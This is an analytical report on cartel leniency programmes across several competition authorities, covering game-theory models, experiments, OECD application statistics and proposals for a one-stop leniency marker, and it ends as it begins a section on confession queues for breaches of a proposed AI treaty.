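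The argument applies less well to countries than to products. If firm A confesses in Brussels but keeps quiet about Brazil, the Brazilian authority's queue stays open, so A can still confess there if an investigation opens. Both models imply that an authority should not treat a confession as a sign that the rest of the cartel is about to collapse. In Choi and Gerlach's model, confessing in one country allows the firms to stay silent in the other.

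### How much depends on the assumptions

The results do not depend on the assumption that a shared confession always leads to a conviction abroad, which the ductile pipe case suggests is extreme. In the earlier example with a €200 million fine and β = 0.3, suppose that a shared confession proves the case in the other country with probability *s*, and that the other authority otherwise has its usual 30% chance. Confessing to only one authority then costs each firm 125 + 175*s* million euros, against 155 million for silence, so partial confession stops being worthwhile once *s* passes about 17%, or 20% when β = 0.5. Even a modest risk that confessing to one authority will lead to a conviction by the other is therefore enough to push firms towards confessing to both or neither.

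The model depends much more on trust. Choi and Gerlach assume that the firms settle on whichever stable plan earns them most. But whenever silence is stable in their model, a race in which both firms confess because each expects the other to is also stable. In a single country with β = 0.3 and a ratio of 8, just under the limit of 8.3, silence is slightly better for A if A is certain that B will stay silent. But if A puts the chance that B will confess at more than about 4%, and expects any confession to end the cartel for good, A should confess. If A put that chance at 50%, the highest ratio at which it would stay silent would fall from 8.3 to 4.4.

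Partial confession requires even more trust between the firms than silence does. They have to agree in advance on which authority to confess to, file there at the same time, accept that one of them will pay the whole fine there, and then keep quiet in the other country. Choi and Gerlach assume that the firms can coordinate on the same authority. Two real companies, each with its own lawyers and directors, might find this very difficult, so the model probably overstates how often cartels would use this plan.

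It also treats the two firms as equals. Isogai and Shen's *Multiproduct firm's reputation and leniency program in multimarket collusion* models a large firm that belongs to cartels in several separate markets, with a different small partner in each. The large firm can punish a partner that cheats by applying for leniency. Once it has a reputation for doing so, its other partners are less likely to cheat, so leniency helps hold the cartels together. A multinational that meets a different local competitor in each country could make the same threat.

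Each company in these models is also a single decision-maker, with no employees who might confess on their own. An employee's tip can start an investigation, which raises α, or strengthen the evidence, which raises β. If the American rewards for tips raised β from 0.3 to 0.5, sharing confessions would encourage companies to confess in the €200 million example, rather than discourage them. But the Sommer case shows that individuals can also make a company less likely to confess, since a manager who fears prison may deny a cartel that his employer would have done better to confess.

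In Choi and Gerlach's model, no firm confesses before an investigation opens, because doing so never benefits the firm. This is close to American practice as described by the lawyers Marshall and colleagues interviewed, who estimated that 80–90% of leniency applications come after an investigation has started. But the model doesn't cover firm A's original problem, in which its head lawyer finds the emails before any authority has heard of the cartel. The model also has no markers. Firms file at the same moment, and one is randomly placed first.

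Finally, the enforcers in these models all punish the same offence. Companies that rig bids for public contracts often bribe officials as well, and a different agency may prosecute the bribes. Luz and Spagnolo (2017) argue in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing* that immunity from the competition authority may fail to attract confessions unless the other agency offers something similar. A confession about the bids exposes the company to punishment for the bribes, much as a confession in one country can expose it in another. Keeping the confession confidential may not help, because a company can hardly explain how it won a contract without mentioning the official it bribed.

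### Laboratory experiments

Researchers can test some of this by paying people to act as cartel members. No published experiment seems to have players face two independent authorities with separate queues. Theory about several enforcers is nearly as scarce, and few of the later works that cite Choi and Gerlach address the topic. Existing experiments can still test the models' assumptions about trust, and a few involve cartels in two markets.

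*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) found that under a leniency programme a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting one by itself. This counts against the treatment of trust in Choi and Gerlach's model and that of Marshall and colleagues, where leniency would achieve nothing in those conditions because silence would be perfectly safe. The players seem to have been deterred mainly by the fear that their partners would cheat and report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more.

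If real companies distrust each other as much as these players did, partial confession should be rarer than the theory suggests, and a second authority would give a nervous partner one more place to report. But these players may have been unusually suspicious. Members of real cartels meet, talk and settle their quarrels, sometimes for decades. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, note that leniency has had less clear effects in experiments with unrestricted communication. Their own experiment allowed such communication and added damages claims by the cartel's victims.

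*Is Amnesty Plus More Successful in Fighting Multimarket Cartels?* (Brisset, Cochard and Lambert, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the two-country problem. Players could form cartels in two markets under one of three policies: no leniency, ordinary leniency, or Amnesty Plus. When fines were low, Amnesty Plus led to more cartels covering both markets and to higher prices. When fines were high, it was no worse than the other policies at preventing such cartels. Players also reported more often than under ordinary leniency, both before any investigation and after a first conviction.

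The low-fine result supports the worry that a generous second chance can make collusion across markets safer. However, an earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *Fighting multi-market cartels* (Brisset, Lambert and Cochard, 2019), compared the American and European approaches and found no sign that Amnesty Plus encouraged cartels, although it did encourage reporting. The size of the fine may explain the difference, as it does in the theory.

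We can learn little about partial confession from either result. In the 2023 experiment, a report in one market ended collusion in both for the rest of the match, so the players could not confess in one market and keep colluding in the other. An experiment that allowed this, with a separate authority for each market, could test Choi and Gerlach's main prediction directly. It would also need to vary what the authorities told each other, since in the model sharing a confession can change the players' behaviour in either direction.

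## Have too many authorities driven confessors away?

Business groups and defence lawyers often argue that the spread of leniency programmes has backfired. BIAC's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) suggests that companies now make fewer applications across several jurisdictions, partly because of the cost of filing in many places and the inconsistency between programmes. According to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on The Future of Effective Leniency* (2024), Bill Baer, a former head of the US Antitrust Division, similarly told a June 2023 meeting that American officials had oversold leniency abroad, and that lawyers found it harder to recommend to clients as more countries adopted it.

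The full claim is that the cost and uncertainty of confessing in many places has reduced applications and so weakened deterrence. For that to be right, four things must be true:

- Companies have applied for leniency less often.
- Confessing to several authorities has become more costly or less predictable.
- That burden caused the fall in applications.
- As a result, companies have less reason to fear joining a cartel.

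### How far applications fell

*Does a Drop in Cartel Decisions Highlight Shifting Patterns of Engagement* (Meester and Westrik, 2022) uses the OECD's yearly survey of competition authorities. The average jurisdiction received 12 leniency applications in 2015 and 4.4 in 2020. Of the 40 jurisdictions with active programmes and complete data, 29 received fewer in 2020 than in 2015, and six received more.

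The OECD's *Antitrust enforcement*, a chapter in its review of the decade, continues the series to 2024. The last column below is an index of applications (2015 = 100), calculated from the rounded yearly changes.

| Year | Change in applications | Level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **2016** | −17% | 83 |
| **2017** | −10% | 75 |
| **2018** | +5% | 78 |
| **2019** | −14% | 67 |
| **2020** | −46% | 36 |
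| **2021** | +12% | 41 |
| **2022** | +23% | 50 |
| **2023** | +58% | 79 |
| **2024** | −20% | 63 |

Applications fell by almost two-thirds in five years, more than doubled in the next three, and then fell by a fifth. An earlier edition of the survey, OECD (2025), counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016, which is consistent with the table. The overall fall is much smaller when measured to 2024 than to 2020 or 2021, where much of the debate stops.

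The series leaves out the United States, which has the oldest programme. At the 2023 meeting, Manish Kumar, then in charge of the Antitrust Division's criminal cases, said numbers for domestic cartels had fluctuated too much to show a trend.

The total also depends heavily on a few countries. Six OECD countries each received more than 100 applications between 2015 and 2021, while 70% received fewer than 50, according to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the meeting. The survey counts first and later confessors together, so a single cartel with many members can noticeably raise a small country's figure.

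The European Commission received three times as many applications in 2022 as in 2020, and A&O Shearman's *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline* reports another rise in 2023. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is only partial. In January 2026 Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartels, still called applications "healthy" (Hirst, 2026, *No-poach, information exchange, non-price collusion are on EU cartel radar, Jaspers says*). The authorities in Singapore and Canada have also reported increases. These recent statements come without figures, and authorities have an interest in appearing to receive many applications.

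The *Global antitrust enforcement report* attributes 11% of competition actions of all kinds in 2025 to leniency, 32% to complaints and 25% to the authorities' own work. The origin of another 29% is unknown, so leniency's true share could be anywhere from 11% to 40%.

A&O Shearman's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* counts 26 decisions in leniency cases in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. The 2025 decisions include two of the Commission's three cartel decisions and all three of the UK's. Investigations that ended in 2025 had lasted 948 days on average, so many of the confessions behind these decisions probably date from 2023 or earlier.

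Leniency's share of cartel investigations can shrink without the number of confessions falling. Lapenta cites a review of the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, in which all but two investigations began with an immunity applicant. According to Freshfields, about half of the Commission's cartel investigations now begin in other ways, and the Commission wants that to continue. Leniency's share fell partly because the Commission got better at finding cartels itself.

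### Whether confessing became more burdensome

The number of leniency programmes has certainly grown, but mostly before applications fell. According to BIAC, most OECD countries adopted their programmes between 2000 and 2010, and Baer thought that leniency had become more complicated in the mid to late 2000s. Companies may have needed several years, and some painful cases, to learn what confessing everywhere involves. But the number of programmes can't explain why applications more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, since a few more countries introduced programmes and there was no wave of abolitions.

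Each filing may have become cheaper or more expensive. Applicants can now search large quantities of documents by computer and interview witnesses by video. The Commission says doing this work used to be slow and expensive. But applicants also have more phones and chat groups to search, and investigations have become longer and less predictable. No one seems to have published figures over time for the cost of confessing in ten countries.

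Surveys give the claim modest support. When the French competition authority questioned companies and lawyers in 2014, both groups ranked the procedure's formalities and deadlines as the main reason not to apply. But in a 2019–20 survey by the law firm Covington and the Brussels School of Competition, only 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators named administrative burden and cooperation requirements as the main reason for the decline in applications. These answers also cover the burden of dealing with a single authority, which would exist even if no others were involved.

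### Whether the burden caused the fall

If having to queue at several authorities deters companies from confessing, reports of international cartels should have fallen more than reports of domestic ones. The European Commission saw roughly this pattern, which is the best evidence for the claim. The European Union's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) describes the Commission's review of its programme, which began in late 2020. Officials consulted lawyers for applicants and for cartel victims, in-house lawyers and other authorities, and studied surveys and past decisions.

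They found a decline, particularly in the number of international cartels reported. They called the reasons complex, but included the growing number of leniency programmes, the differences between them, and the effects of events in one jurisdiction on another. They thought these factors made applications more expensive and their results less predictable.

However, the Commission published no figures for the two kinds of cartel, and damages claims would produce the same pattern. A cartel that sold in twenty countries exposes its members to more courts as well as more authorities, and if one of those countries is the United States, the claims may be larger than all the fines. So the fall in international cases does not show whether companies were deterred by having to apply to several authorities or by the risk of damages claims. Baer said there was no clear empirical evidence for why applications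 had declined, and offered rising costs as a possible explanation.

The French authority's latest study, published in January 2026, suggests otherwise. It surveyed the views of more than 60 competition lawyers and other practitioners. According to LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026), they ranked an application to another authority among the stronger reasons to apply in France, not far behind the prospect of a lower fine. Applications in France have grown by an average of 45% a year since 2020, and 70% of them come from foreign companies.

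This makes sense for a company that has already decided to confess somewhere. Once firm A has told Brussels about the mirror cartel, staying silent in Paris offers it little protection. But a company that considers all the authorities and decides to tell none of them never appears in the French figures. More queues could therefore mean that fewer companies confess, even as each one that does files more applications.

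Companies can also respond to the burden by confessing in fewer places. BIAC says applicants tend to single out the jurisdictions where they face the least risk. If A files with four authorities instead of twelve, the worldwide count of leniency applications drops by eight, although the cartel is no longer secret.

Some companies are seeking leniency again even though applying to several authorities is still a burden. Jones Day reported in February 2026 that Asian companies had resumed applying to the Commission for leniency after several years in which none had. Nobody has said how many resumed or why, so this shows only that the number of authorities does not always determine whether companies apply.

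### Other explanations

Lapenta concluded that no single explanation could account for the decline, and that the mix of causes varied between countries. At the 2023 meeting, Germany reported a significant fall in applications and Türkiye no significant fall, while Lithuania, Ukraine and New Zealand reported increases.

**A lower risk of detection** best explains the 46% fall in leniency applications in 2020. Dawn raids on suspected cartels fell by 64% that year. In other years, fewer raids could result from fewer confessions, since confessions often lead to raids. But in 2020 the pandemic stopped officials from travelling, so the risk of a raid fell for a reason unrelated to leniency. The Commission resumed its raids in the second half of 2021, and the applications it received doubled in 2022.

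Raids explain the rest of the recovery less well. On the OECD's figures, raids in 2023 were still almost 40% below their 2019 level, while applications were about 18% above theirs. Authorities may have made up the difference by finding cartels in other ways. Before the pandemic, they may have weakened their leniency programmes by relying on confessions and neglecting other detection, which gave companies less to fear from staying silent.

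The Commission's review listed damages claims first among the reasons for the decline, and found that they mattered most to companies considering immunity, whose cartel might otherwise stay hidden. In the 2026 French study, 93% of respondents said that the risk of claims still deters applications, yet French applications were growing rapidly at the time. The risk may deter companies, but to explain the changes in the number of applications, it would have to have become a stronger deterrent when applications fell and a weaker one when they rose.

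New damages laws could have discouraged leniency applications in Europe in the late 2010s. But Lapenta found that applications in some countries began to fall before the laws took effect, and also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages claims had not recently changed. In a laboratory experiment that Lapenta describes, players reported less often when damages were possible, but the difference was not statistically significant.

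**Criminal penalties.** South Africa made cartels a crime for individuals in 2016 without letting those individuals apply for immunity, and BIAC says that leniency applications fell immediately. Australia also received fewer applications in the four years after it introduced prison sentences in 2009. In New Zealand, however, applications increased significantly after it made cartels a crime in 2021. The number of applications may depend more on whether the new law protects the employees who have to cooperate than on the penalty itself.

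Lapenta found that countries tend to receive few applications in a programme's early years, the most when it is between 12 and 24 years old, and fewer after that. Programmes adopted between 2000 and 2004 were 16 to 20 years old in 2020, still within the range with the most applications, so their age alone would not predict a collapse in applications. The pattern also comes more from comparing different countries at one time than from following each country over time, and age does not itself cause applications to rise or fall. An old programme might attract fewer applications because it has deterred cartels, because companies have learned to hide them, or because the authority has stopped looking for them.

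**Successful deterrence.** From 2016 to 2018, authorities imposed some of the largest competition fines ever, including €2.93 billion for a cartel of truck makers. Companies may have responded by colluding less, in which case the fall in applications would be good news.

**More complicated cartels.** In France, applications about simple price fixing or market sharing are now relatively rare. A company that has exchanged information, or agreed with a rival not to hire its staff, may be unsure whether it has anything to confess. The Commission introduced no-names consultations partly to settle such doubts.

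The number of authorities changed too slowly to explain either the collapse of 2020 or the recovery after it. It could explain part of the decline before 2020, chiefly for international cartels, but several other things were changing then too, and nobody has separated the effect of more authorities from that of more damages claims.

### What a count of applications cannot show

The number of applications is the product of three others: how many cartels exist, what share of them someone reports, and how many applications each reported cartel produces. Suppose that 100 cartels exist, that members confess to 10% of them, and that each of those leads to 12 applications to various authorities. The total is 120. It could fall by half in at least three ways:

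| | Cartels | Share reported | Applications per reported cartel | Total applications | Cartels still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 100 | 10% | 12 | 120 | 90 |
| **Fewer cartels** | 50 | 10% | 12 | 60 | 45 |
| **Fewer confessions** | 100 | 5% | 12 | 60 | 95 |
| **Fewer filings each** | 100 | 10% | 6 | 60 | 90 |

Deterrence has worked in the second row. It may soon weaken in the third, because companies can see that cartels are less likely to be betrayed. In the last row, the authorities receive less paperwork and may have lost some fines, but they expose as many cartels as before.

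Authorities could identify the last case by counting cartels as well as applications. Those counts would not distinguish the other two cases from each other, because in both of them companies report five cartels and file 60 applications. They differ only in the cartels that nobody has found. BIAC was confident about the burden on companies, but said that it could not tell whether fewer cartels were now active.

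Other enforcement figures do not solve the problem. The number of cartel decisions per year fell by only 18% between 2015 and 2020, but Meester and Westrik warn that a decision usually comes several years after an investigation opens, so these decisions partly reflect earlier confessions.

Lapenta cites studies from the EU and the United States suggesting that authorities have missed a large and fairly constant share of cartels for decades, and takes this as evidence against the idea that applications fell because hidden cartels became rarer. But the studies rest on strong assumptions, and a constant share is also compatible with fewer cartels. If the number of cartels halved and authorities still missed the same proportion, applications could halve too.

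Even a real fall in confessions might not weaken deterrence. Lapenta describes a model by Harrington and Chang in which a leniency programme reduces the number of cartels if the authority keeps up its other enforcement, but can increase the number if leniency cases take staff away from other cases. If fewer confessions free those staff to look for cartels themselves, as the Commission has tried to do, companies may have as much to fear as before.

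Authorities could help answer this question by publishing, after a case closes, how many other authorities received a leniency application about the same cartel, when they received it, and whether an investigation had already begun. Researchers could then compare domestic and international cartels before and after a major jurisdiction opened a new queue for leniency applicants, and separately before and after it made damages claims easier.

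Estimating the number of hidden cartels is harder. An authority could thoroughly investigate a random sample of public tenders. Repeating this every few years would show whether bid rigging was becoming rarer, but it would reveal little about price fixing in private markets, and the authority would spend much of its time investigating honest bidders.

Surveys are a cheaper way to find out whether the number of authorities has kept companies from confessing. The EU has commissioned one on how far its enforcement deters companies, but according to the OECD no authority measures deterrence continuously. A useful survey would ask lawyers about clients who considered confessing but decided against it, including how many authorities those clients would have had to approach and what changed their minds.

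## Proposals for one marker valid everywhere

If separate queues keep some companies from confessing, authorities could let a company apply once and have the date of that application count in every participating authority's queue. Lawyers and business groups have proposed such a one-stop marker since 2012.

The marker would fix A's place without deciding whether A deserves immunity. Two more ambitious schemes would let one authority make that decision for the others, or give one authority the whole case:

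| | A's place in the queue | Decision on immunity | Investigation and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-stop marker** | One filing counts everywhere | Each authority | Each authority |
| **One-stop decision** | One filing counts everywhere | One authority, for all | Each authority |
| **Lead authority** | One filing counts everywhere | The lead authority | The lead authority |

The EU's competition authorities considered one-stop decisions in 2006 and found them unrealistic, even among neighbouring countries that apply the same ban on cartels. The main proposals for cartels that reach beyond the EU are limited to a one-stop marker.

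### How the 2012 plan would work

The fullest plan is in Taladay's *Time for a Global “One-Stop Shop” for Leniency Markers*, an article by an American competition lawyer that first appeared in 2012. BIAC attached it to its own submission for an OECD meeting in December 2014. The procedure has six steps:

1. A contacts a clearinghouse, an authority that receives filings on behalf of the others. Taladay suggested the US Department of Justice, the European Commission, or both.
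2. A chooses which participating authorities should receive its filing. If thirty take part and A could have broken the law in only twenty of their territories, it can name those twenty.
3. A gives its name and address, the reason for its concern, the other cartel members, the products and territories, and the duration and nature of the conduct.
4. The clearinghouse checks that nothing is missing and alerts the chosen authorities, giving them an official date and time for the filing.
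5. Each authority checks its own records. If a rival has already asked it for a marker for the same conduct, it can reject A's marker, but only for its own territory.
6. A has a common first period of at least 30 to 45 days to perfect the marker with each authority, under that authority's own rules.

Taladay left extensions open. The authorities could agree on common conditions for them, or A could ask each authority separately.

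Each authority would still judge A's evidence, decide whether to grant immunity, and choose whether to pursue the cartel. Authorities with discretion to refuse markers could keep it. Only a company seeking first place could use the scheme, because authorities differ too much in how they treat later applicants. If B came second, it would have to apply to each authority separately, as it does now.

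Suppose A files in Washington at 10:00 on a Tuesday and also names Brussels, Tokyo and Brasília. B applied in Brasília on Monday and applies in Tokyo at 10:30 on Tuesday, Washington time, half an hour before the alert about A's filing arrives there. B stays first in Brasília. A should be first in Tokyo because its official filing time is 10:00, but only if the Japanese authority checks with the clearinghouse before promising B anything.

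The outcome is still split. The scheme would stop B from overtaking A after A files, but it would not undo a place in the queue that B already holds, or protect A in any jurisdiction that A failed to name. BIAC therefore overstated the scheme's effect when it told the OECD that it would eliminate the possibility of different first applicants in different jurisdictions.

Taladay's model was the Patent Cooperation Treaty. An inventor files one international application, and patent offices in more than 140 countries recognise its filing date, while each office still decides whether to grant a patent. In a footnote, he mentioned that a leniency system could copy the treaty more closely by giving applicants a filing date that other authorities would have to respect. He did not develop the idea, because it would need a way to make applicants move quickly. Patents are also an easier case, because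 an inventor describes an invention that already exists, whereas A has to describe a cartel it has barely begun to investigate.

### How authorities responded

The OECD's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programmes* (2014), a staff note for the December meeting, took no position on the plan. It found clear advantages for companies, but not enough evidence that authorities would receive additional confessions.

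According to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Markers* (2015), three participants answered BIAC. Bill Baer, who chaired the meeting, found the idea potentially appealing but thought differences between leniency systems might make it hard to achieve for now. He also questioned whether deterrence requires every affected country to act against a cartel.

The EU delegation reported that discussions in the European Competition Network had revealed serious challenges to a single marker valid everywhere. The authority that received a filing would have to find out whether immunity was still available in every country the cartel might have affected. This would take time and raise the risk of leaks when secrecy matters most.

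Canada called the scheme a worthy objective but doubted that it would improve efficiency, partly because a prosecutor often has the final say on immunity in countries where cartels are crimes. BIAC acknowledged the difficulties and referred the delegates to its paper. The summary records no offer from any authority to try the scheme.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) took up the idea next, presenting its own version in October 2015 at an International Competition Network workshop in Cartagena, Colombia. An applicant would ask one authority for a marker, which would then be valid everywhere the cartel operated. Clifford Chance's *ICN discusses international anti-cartel enforcement* (2015) reports that the Network and the OECD received the proposal "with great interest", but a partner at the firm had presented it. The ICC promoted the proposal again in Singapore in 2016, at a meeting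 held alongside the Network's annual forum.

In 2018 BIAC renewed its proposal, describing the aim as a "priority date", a term from patent law, but otherwise keeping the same mechanism. In 2023 BIAC gave the proposal one paragraph in a broader appeal for leniency programmes to converge. It also quoted Lapenta's background paper, which describes a similar OECD model from 2022. In that model, an applicant would file with one body or designated authority, which would notify all the affected jurisdictions.

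No group of authorities appears to have adopted a one-stop marker. The ICC's own 2022 manual still covers each jurisdiction's programme separately. The EU's summary applications remain the closest device, and Austria's delegation described them at the 2014 meeting as markers with a European dimension. But A still has to file one with each national authority.

### The argument for a single filing

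The case for a one-stop marker has four premises:

1. With separate queues, a company can come first with one authority and second with another.
2. This risk makes some companies confess later, less fully or not at all.
3. A single filing would remove most of the risk.
4. Authorities would gain more from the extra confessions than the scheme would cost them.

The DHL case is enough to establish the first premise, and Taladay wrote that split outcomes had occurred in at least several high-profile cartels.

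The second premise is harder to prove. BIAC argued that a company with immunity in one country but not another may have to play down in the second what it has admitted in the first. That is plausible, and it would make the company a worse witness in both. The debate over falling applications has not settled whether this risk stops companies from confessing at all.

BIAC also cited an informal 2013 poll of 150 experienced cartel lawyers. None had worked on a case with more than ten leniency applications, although more than fifty jurisdictions enforced cartel laws. The poll suggests that companies routinely do not apply for leniency from smaller authorities, but it provides no evidence about companies that never confess.

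The third premise depends on how much A has to say in its single filing. In the earlier example, A prepared filings for Washington, Tokyo, Brussels and Brasília, and each hour of delay risked losing a first place. Suppose that there are also twenty smaller authorities. At each of them A has €5 million at stake, a 0.5% chance per hour that a rival gets ahead, and two hours of work to do. A's expected losses from missing first place, in millions of euros, are roughly as follows:

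| How A files | Four authorities | Twenty-four authorities |
|---|---|---|
| **Separately, with one team** | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| **Separately, with a team for each authority** | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| **Once, with the information Brussels requires** | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| **Once, with the information Washington requires** | 1.9 | 2.4 |

With only four authorities, a one-stop marker that required as much information as Brussels does would leave A slightly worse off, because every queue would stay open during the four hours needed to prepare the request. With twenty-four authorities, the marker would cut the loss by more than half for a company with one team. A company that could afford twenty-four teams would lose even less by filing separately, not counting the teams' fees.

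BIAC proposed the Commission's list of requirements as the benchmark because it covers what the United States and almost every other authority ask for. Yet in the same submission, BIAC complained that these requirements were extensive and that asking for too much discourages companies from coming forward. Its benchmark would make it easier for authorities to agree, but applicants would lose much of the benefit.

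The OECD note supports the fourth premise with a rough calculation. If a one-stop marker exposed one more average-sized cartel for every hundred, it could save tens of millions of dollars a year, more than the annual budget of a medium-sized authority. The benefit could therefore be large even if the effect on confessions were too small to measure. But the calculation assumes that the marker would expose the extra cartel, and nobody has shown that it would.

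### Objections to the scheme

Authorities would first have to agree on a deadline. Of the 43 jurisdictions with markers that the OECD reviewed in 2014, 25 set the period case by case. Among the rest, it ran from two weeks in Japan and Sweden to 90 days in Chile. Japan's delegation defended its short period as a way to protect raids. But Japan could already allow one or two months in complex cases or for foreign applicants. Many international cartels would fall into those categories, so the gap between countries is smaller than these figures suggest.

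A shared description of the cartel would be harder to achieve. Suppose B already holds markers for "car cameras" in Canberra and Tokyo, and A makes a one-stop filing for mirrors with built-in cameras. Australian officials said in 2014 that when they are unsure whether a marker is available, they prefer to say it is not. So even with a single filing date, they might reject A's filing, while Tokyo might treat the two cartels as separate and accept it.

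Taladay's design partly answers the EU's objection about checking every country, because the clearinghouse only passes on the filing and each authority checks its own records. But A would not know its position with every authority until the last one replied. By then it would have confessed to all of them, including any that turned it down.

Filing separately in each country can make a confession harder to keep confidential. The company has to hire local lawyers, and it must tell each firm who was in the cartel so that the firm can check whether it already represents one of them. In a small country, A may have to approach several firms before it finds one that is free to act. A one-stop marker would let A secure its place before making those calls, but A would still have to make them later because it needs local lawyers to perfect the marker. For this reason, *Precisamos mesmo de um balcão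 único para em leniências internacionais?* (2020), a Brazilian study of international leniency cases, expresses doubt that fewer people would learn of the confession.

Because the scheme would alert many authorities at once, a single leak could ruin all their investigations. The OECD's staff expected authorities to be reluctant to join with others that could not keep secrets or would not coordinate raids. They suggested starting with a few authorities that already trust one another.

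Some authorities do not offer markers. According to Taladay, the authority in most jurisdictions sets its own marker procedure, so it could create or change a marker without new legislation. Countries where the law fixes the procedure might have to stay out of the shared system at first. Jurisdictions without a leniency programme should not receive the alert, since the applicant would be giving them a reason to investigate and getting nothing in return.

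Canada's point about prosecutors is weaker than it first appears, because Canada already offered markers under its own divided system and a one-stop marker would not change the prosecutor's role.

Taladay insisted that authorities would give up no sovereignty. They would keep every decision about immunity and punishment but lose some control over who gets the first chance to become their main witness. If B brought CADE a complete set of meeting notes an hour after A had filed three emails in Washington, CADE would have to put A first. CADE's own marker can have the same effect when both companies apply in Brasília, but under the proposal CADE would be turning B away because of a filing made to another authority.

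A company could also claim markers it doesn't need. With little more effort than naming twenty authorities, A could name all thirty and block B in ten countries where only B had sold mirrors. A could let those markers lapse after 45 days, but by then B might have decided to stay silent. Taladay assumed that companies would name only the places where they had something to confess, and he allowed them to withdraw. A stronger safeguard would be to make A state briefly what it sold in each country it named, and let the authority refuse the marker if A had sold nothing there.

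Honest mistakes would cause similar trouble. Taladay cites a 2012 estimate by a senior US official that about a third of leniency applicants in the United States drop their marker, mostly because they find that nobody broke the law. In most of those cases, a one-stop marker might have alerted twenty authorities to a cartel that did not exist.

Somebody also has to run the register. The Department of Justice and the Commission have the experience, but according to the Brazilian study, other authorities would be unlikely to accept either. The study considers the OECD and the United Nations trade body, UNCTAD, but favors the International Competition Network, which most authorities have joined. The members would also have to share the costs and settle disputes. The OECD's staff saw an advantage in a single point of entry, because if several authorities could receive filings, two companies might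 file in different cities at almost the same moment.

### Twelve cartels in Brazil and the EU

The Brazilian study is the only one of these works to compare actual cases. It identified sixteen international cartel cases with a leniency agreement that CADE had decided by September 2019. CADE closed two of them because nobody had proved an effect in Brazil. In twelve of the other fourteen, the European Commission had also punished a cartel in the same market after a leniency application. The same company had leniency from both authorities in eight cases. In four, the companies were different:

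| Cartel | Leniency in Brazil | Immunity in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory chips** | NEC (partial) | Micron |
| **Television tubes** | Samsung | Chunghwa |
| **Computer monitor tubes** | Samsung | Chunghwa |
| **LCD panels** | Chi Mei (partial) | Samsung |

In all four cases, the company that had confessed first in Brussels reached a settlement with CADE. Settlements in these cases brought in R$192 million, including payments from other companies. The study concludes that split outcomes did not weaken enforcement, and that a confession abroad may even make companies hurry to CADE. It therefore argues that Brazil does not need a one-stop marker, and recommends that authorities instead harmonise their deadlines and information requirements and cooperate more closely.

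This is reasonable evidence that an authority can still punish a cartel when another company is first elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about whether companies need a one-stop marker. The comparison includes only cartels in which somebody confessed to both authorities, so it leaves out any company that the two queues deterred. The study also does not show what CADE would have collected, or how quickly, if the same company had come first in both places.

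The sample is also smaller when counted by EU decision, because the Commission dealt with both kinds of tube in one decision, and with hydrogen peroxide and sodium perborate in another. That count gives ten cartels, three of which had a split outcome. On either count, roughly a third of the cases were split, which supports the first premise of the argument for a one-stop marker. Samsung was first in Brazil but not in Brussels for tubes, and first in Brussels but not in Brazil for LCD panels.

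The study is stronger evidence against the claim that a common first confessor would help authorities coordinate. Among the eight cases with the same applicant, it found only one in which CADE coordinated its investigation with the other authorities. In that case, the Brazilian, American and EU authorities simultaneously raided makers of refrigerator compressors in February 2009, after the applicant had signed a waiver. The study attributes the coordination to much of the evidence being in Brazil. With a one-stop marker, more authorities would learn about a cartel at the same time, but they would still need waivers and a reason to work together.

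Harmonising the rules, as the study recommends, would make A's filings cheaper to prepare, but B could still reach another authority first.

### Giving the whole case to a lead authority

Baer doubts whether every country needs to punish a cartel, which suggests letting one authority take the lead. If Brussels handled the mirror case for every authority, A would confess once and receive one decision. There would be only one queue, so there could be no split outcome.

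The EU has part of a single-marker system, since the Commission can take a case away from the national authorities. The Commission and those authorities share a treaty and a court, but no such institution connects the Commission with the authorities in Brazil or Japan.

A lead authority would also have to punish B for harm in other countries. If Brussels fined B only for sales in Europe and no other authority fined it, B would pay less than it does today, and A would gain less by confessing. If Brussels fined B for sales in Brazil too, the Brazilian government would want a say in the amount and probably a share of the money. Based on Garcia and colleagues' model, a government that wanted to protect its exporters might also use the lead role to delay the case.

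Authorities can instead defer to one another case by case, as Canada did after the United States fined Nishikawa. That requires no treaty, but A can't count on it when deciding whether to confess.

### Why the idea has stalled

The documented reasons against a single marker are that officials saw practical difficulties in 2014 and that the OECD's staff noted a lack of evidence that more companies would confess. No authority seems to have published a formal reply to the ICC's proposal, so these remarks are the best available account of the official view.

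Commentators have inferred other reasons. The Brazilian study describes mistrust between authorities as the greatest obstacle, especially doubts among authorities in richer countries that newer ones can keep a confession secret. The OECD note anticipated this concern, but no delegation at the 2014 meeting named an authority it did not trust. BIAC suggested at the time that the idea had received little attention because many leniency and marker systems were still new. That explanation has become less convincing as those systems have aged.

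The uneven distribution of benefits may matter as much. Taladay acknowledged that the scheme could not work without the United States and the European Commission, and that companies nearly always confess to one or both first. These two authorities would have to do most of the work, while the extra applications would go mainly to smaller authorities that companies now leave out. Even those applications are uncertain, because A could still choose not to name the smaller authorities.

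## A confession queue for breaches of an AI treaty

A treaty to limit AI development could include a shared confession queue from the beginning, because such treaties are still only proposals and their drafters have no existing queues to work around. A single marker for cartels would have to fit around dozens of existing leniency programmes, and the proposal stalled partly because officials feared leaks and saw little evidence that it would bring extra confessions. But the drafters of AI treaties have written far more about employees who report a breach than about companies that confess to one.

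### What treaty proposals offer people who report

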